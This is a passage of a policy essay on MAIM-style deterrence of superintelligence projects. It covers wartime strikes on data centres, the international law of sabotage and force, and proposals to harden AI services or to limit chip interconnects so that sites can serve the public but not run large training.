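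The attacks in the Gulf and Ukraine are poor evidence about restraint in peacetime because the wars there had already begun. A state already under bombardment adds little to its danger by attacking one more building. If the United States or China struck one of the other's data centres in peacetime, it could start a war between nuclear powers, so fear of retaliation should be stronger than it was in those wars.

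Punishment still worked poorly as a deterrent. Ukraine hit Russian data centres in October, partly to show that it could answer Russia's attacks on Kyiv's data centres, but Russia attacked another one in Dnipro in December. Russia might have attacked more of them if Ukraine had not retaliated.

There is clearer evidence that denial limited damage than that it deterred attacks. MiroHost's reserve capacity protected most of its customers, but Russia destroyed the company's building anyway, perhaps without knowing about the reserve. Iran struck Amazon's Bahrain sites in July even though the customers had left. An attacker who wants revenge or a dramatic fire still gains from hitting an unused building. These cases also cannot show how often denial deterred an attack, because a state that decides an attack is pointless seldom announces it.

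In April, Iran threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, the AI site in Abu Dhabi, but it had not done so when *AI Sovereignty* was published. Fear of retaliation could explain why, but so could air defences or a lack of interest in an unfinished building.

### The law on sabotage and force in peacetime

Hendrycks and Khoja say that other states could see a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war, and that sabotage in response could be self-defence. Current international law gives this argument little support. The UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force between states and preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice found no general rule limiting a state's armaments, apart from limits the state has accepted. Building a powerful AI system therefore breaks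 no general rule and is not an armed attack.

The legality of MAIM's responses depends on what they do:

- **Espionage.** No general rule of international law forbids it, although it breaks the target country's own laws.
- **Covert sabotage.** Degrading a training run without breaking any equipment is probably not a use of force. It may still be illegal intervention, which means coercing a state over matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Many states would also call it a violation of sovereignty, but Britain does not accept a separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations.
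- **Destructive cyberattacks.** The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* compares their scale and effects with those of ordinary weapons. Malware that burned thousands of chips would probably be a use of force.
- **Missile strikes.** These are force, and a serious strike would be an armed attack that gave the victim a right to defend itself.

Many states accept that a country may act against an attack that is about to happen. Under the traditional standard, which comes from a nineteenth-century dispute between Britain and the United States, the need for self-defence must leave no choice of means and no time to deliberate. A strike on a project that might produce a dangerous weapon in several months would not meet it. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Some American lawyers would allow a strike at the last chance to prevent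 an attack. This is closer to the reasoning behind MAIM, but even these lawyers look for evidence that the enemy intends to attack.

Threatening an attack can be illegal, as well as carrying it out. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that declaring a readiness to use force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. A public promise to bomb any data centre that ran an intelligence recursion would therefore probably be unlawful, but the ban on threatening force would not cover a promise of minor cyber sabotage.

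If the United States and China banned fully automated AI research by treaty, a violation by one would allow the other to take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts meant to make the violator comply. These could include some cyber operations but not force. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to become more accepting of sabotage as governments understand the danger. Until states accept such a change, a country that bombs a rival's data centre in peacetime would probably be the aggressor under international law.

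### Vulnerable projects and protected services

Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. They would treat a rival that does so and refuses to negotiate as having confirmed its belligerent intentions. But hardening measures such as shelters, spare generators and distant copies of a model also protect the hospitals and banks that use it. A laboratory that reached SL5, the level meant to withstand the most capable states, would be safer from theft but would also alarm its rivals more.

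MAIM's supporters also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, which requires good security. They would therefore need protection that stops a criminal gang but not a rival superpower. This might be possible for physical defences, since a fence can stop burglars but not missiles. It is much harder for software, because criminals can exploit the same unpatched flaw as a foreign intelligence service.

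Placing data centres far from cities would protect city residents from an attack on those sites, but a hospital 500 kilometres away would still lose its AI service if the attacked site both trained new models and handled the hospital's requests. Moving public services to separate sites would help, provided that rivals could check that nobody used those sites for training.

Scher and Thiergart describe a possible way to let a data center serve the public efficiently while preventing its use for large training runs. Training across many chips requires them to exchange far more data than answering questions does, so inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but severely limit their connection to other groups. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring. A rival would have less reason to attack such a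 site, and its owner could protect it without seeming to hide a race for superintelligence. An army could still run a finished model there, so the limit would not settle the site's status in war.

Researchers at RAND would abandon deliberate vulnerability altogether. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while watching each other closely and staying roughly level. Both would also disperse, harden and duplicate their AI systems so that neither could gain much from a surprise attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

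These proposals would serve people who depend on shared AI services much better than MAIM would, because every backup and shelter would also protect those services. But they would also make a reckless project harder to stop. If a government or company were about to lose control of a dangerous system, the distributed copies and protected power supplies that had kept its services running would keep that system running too.
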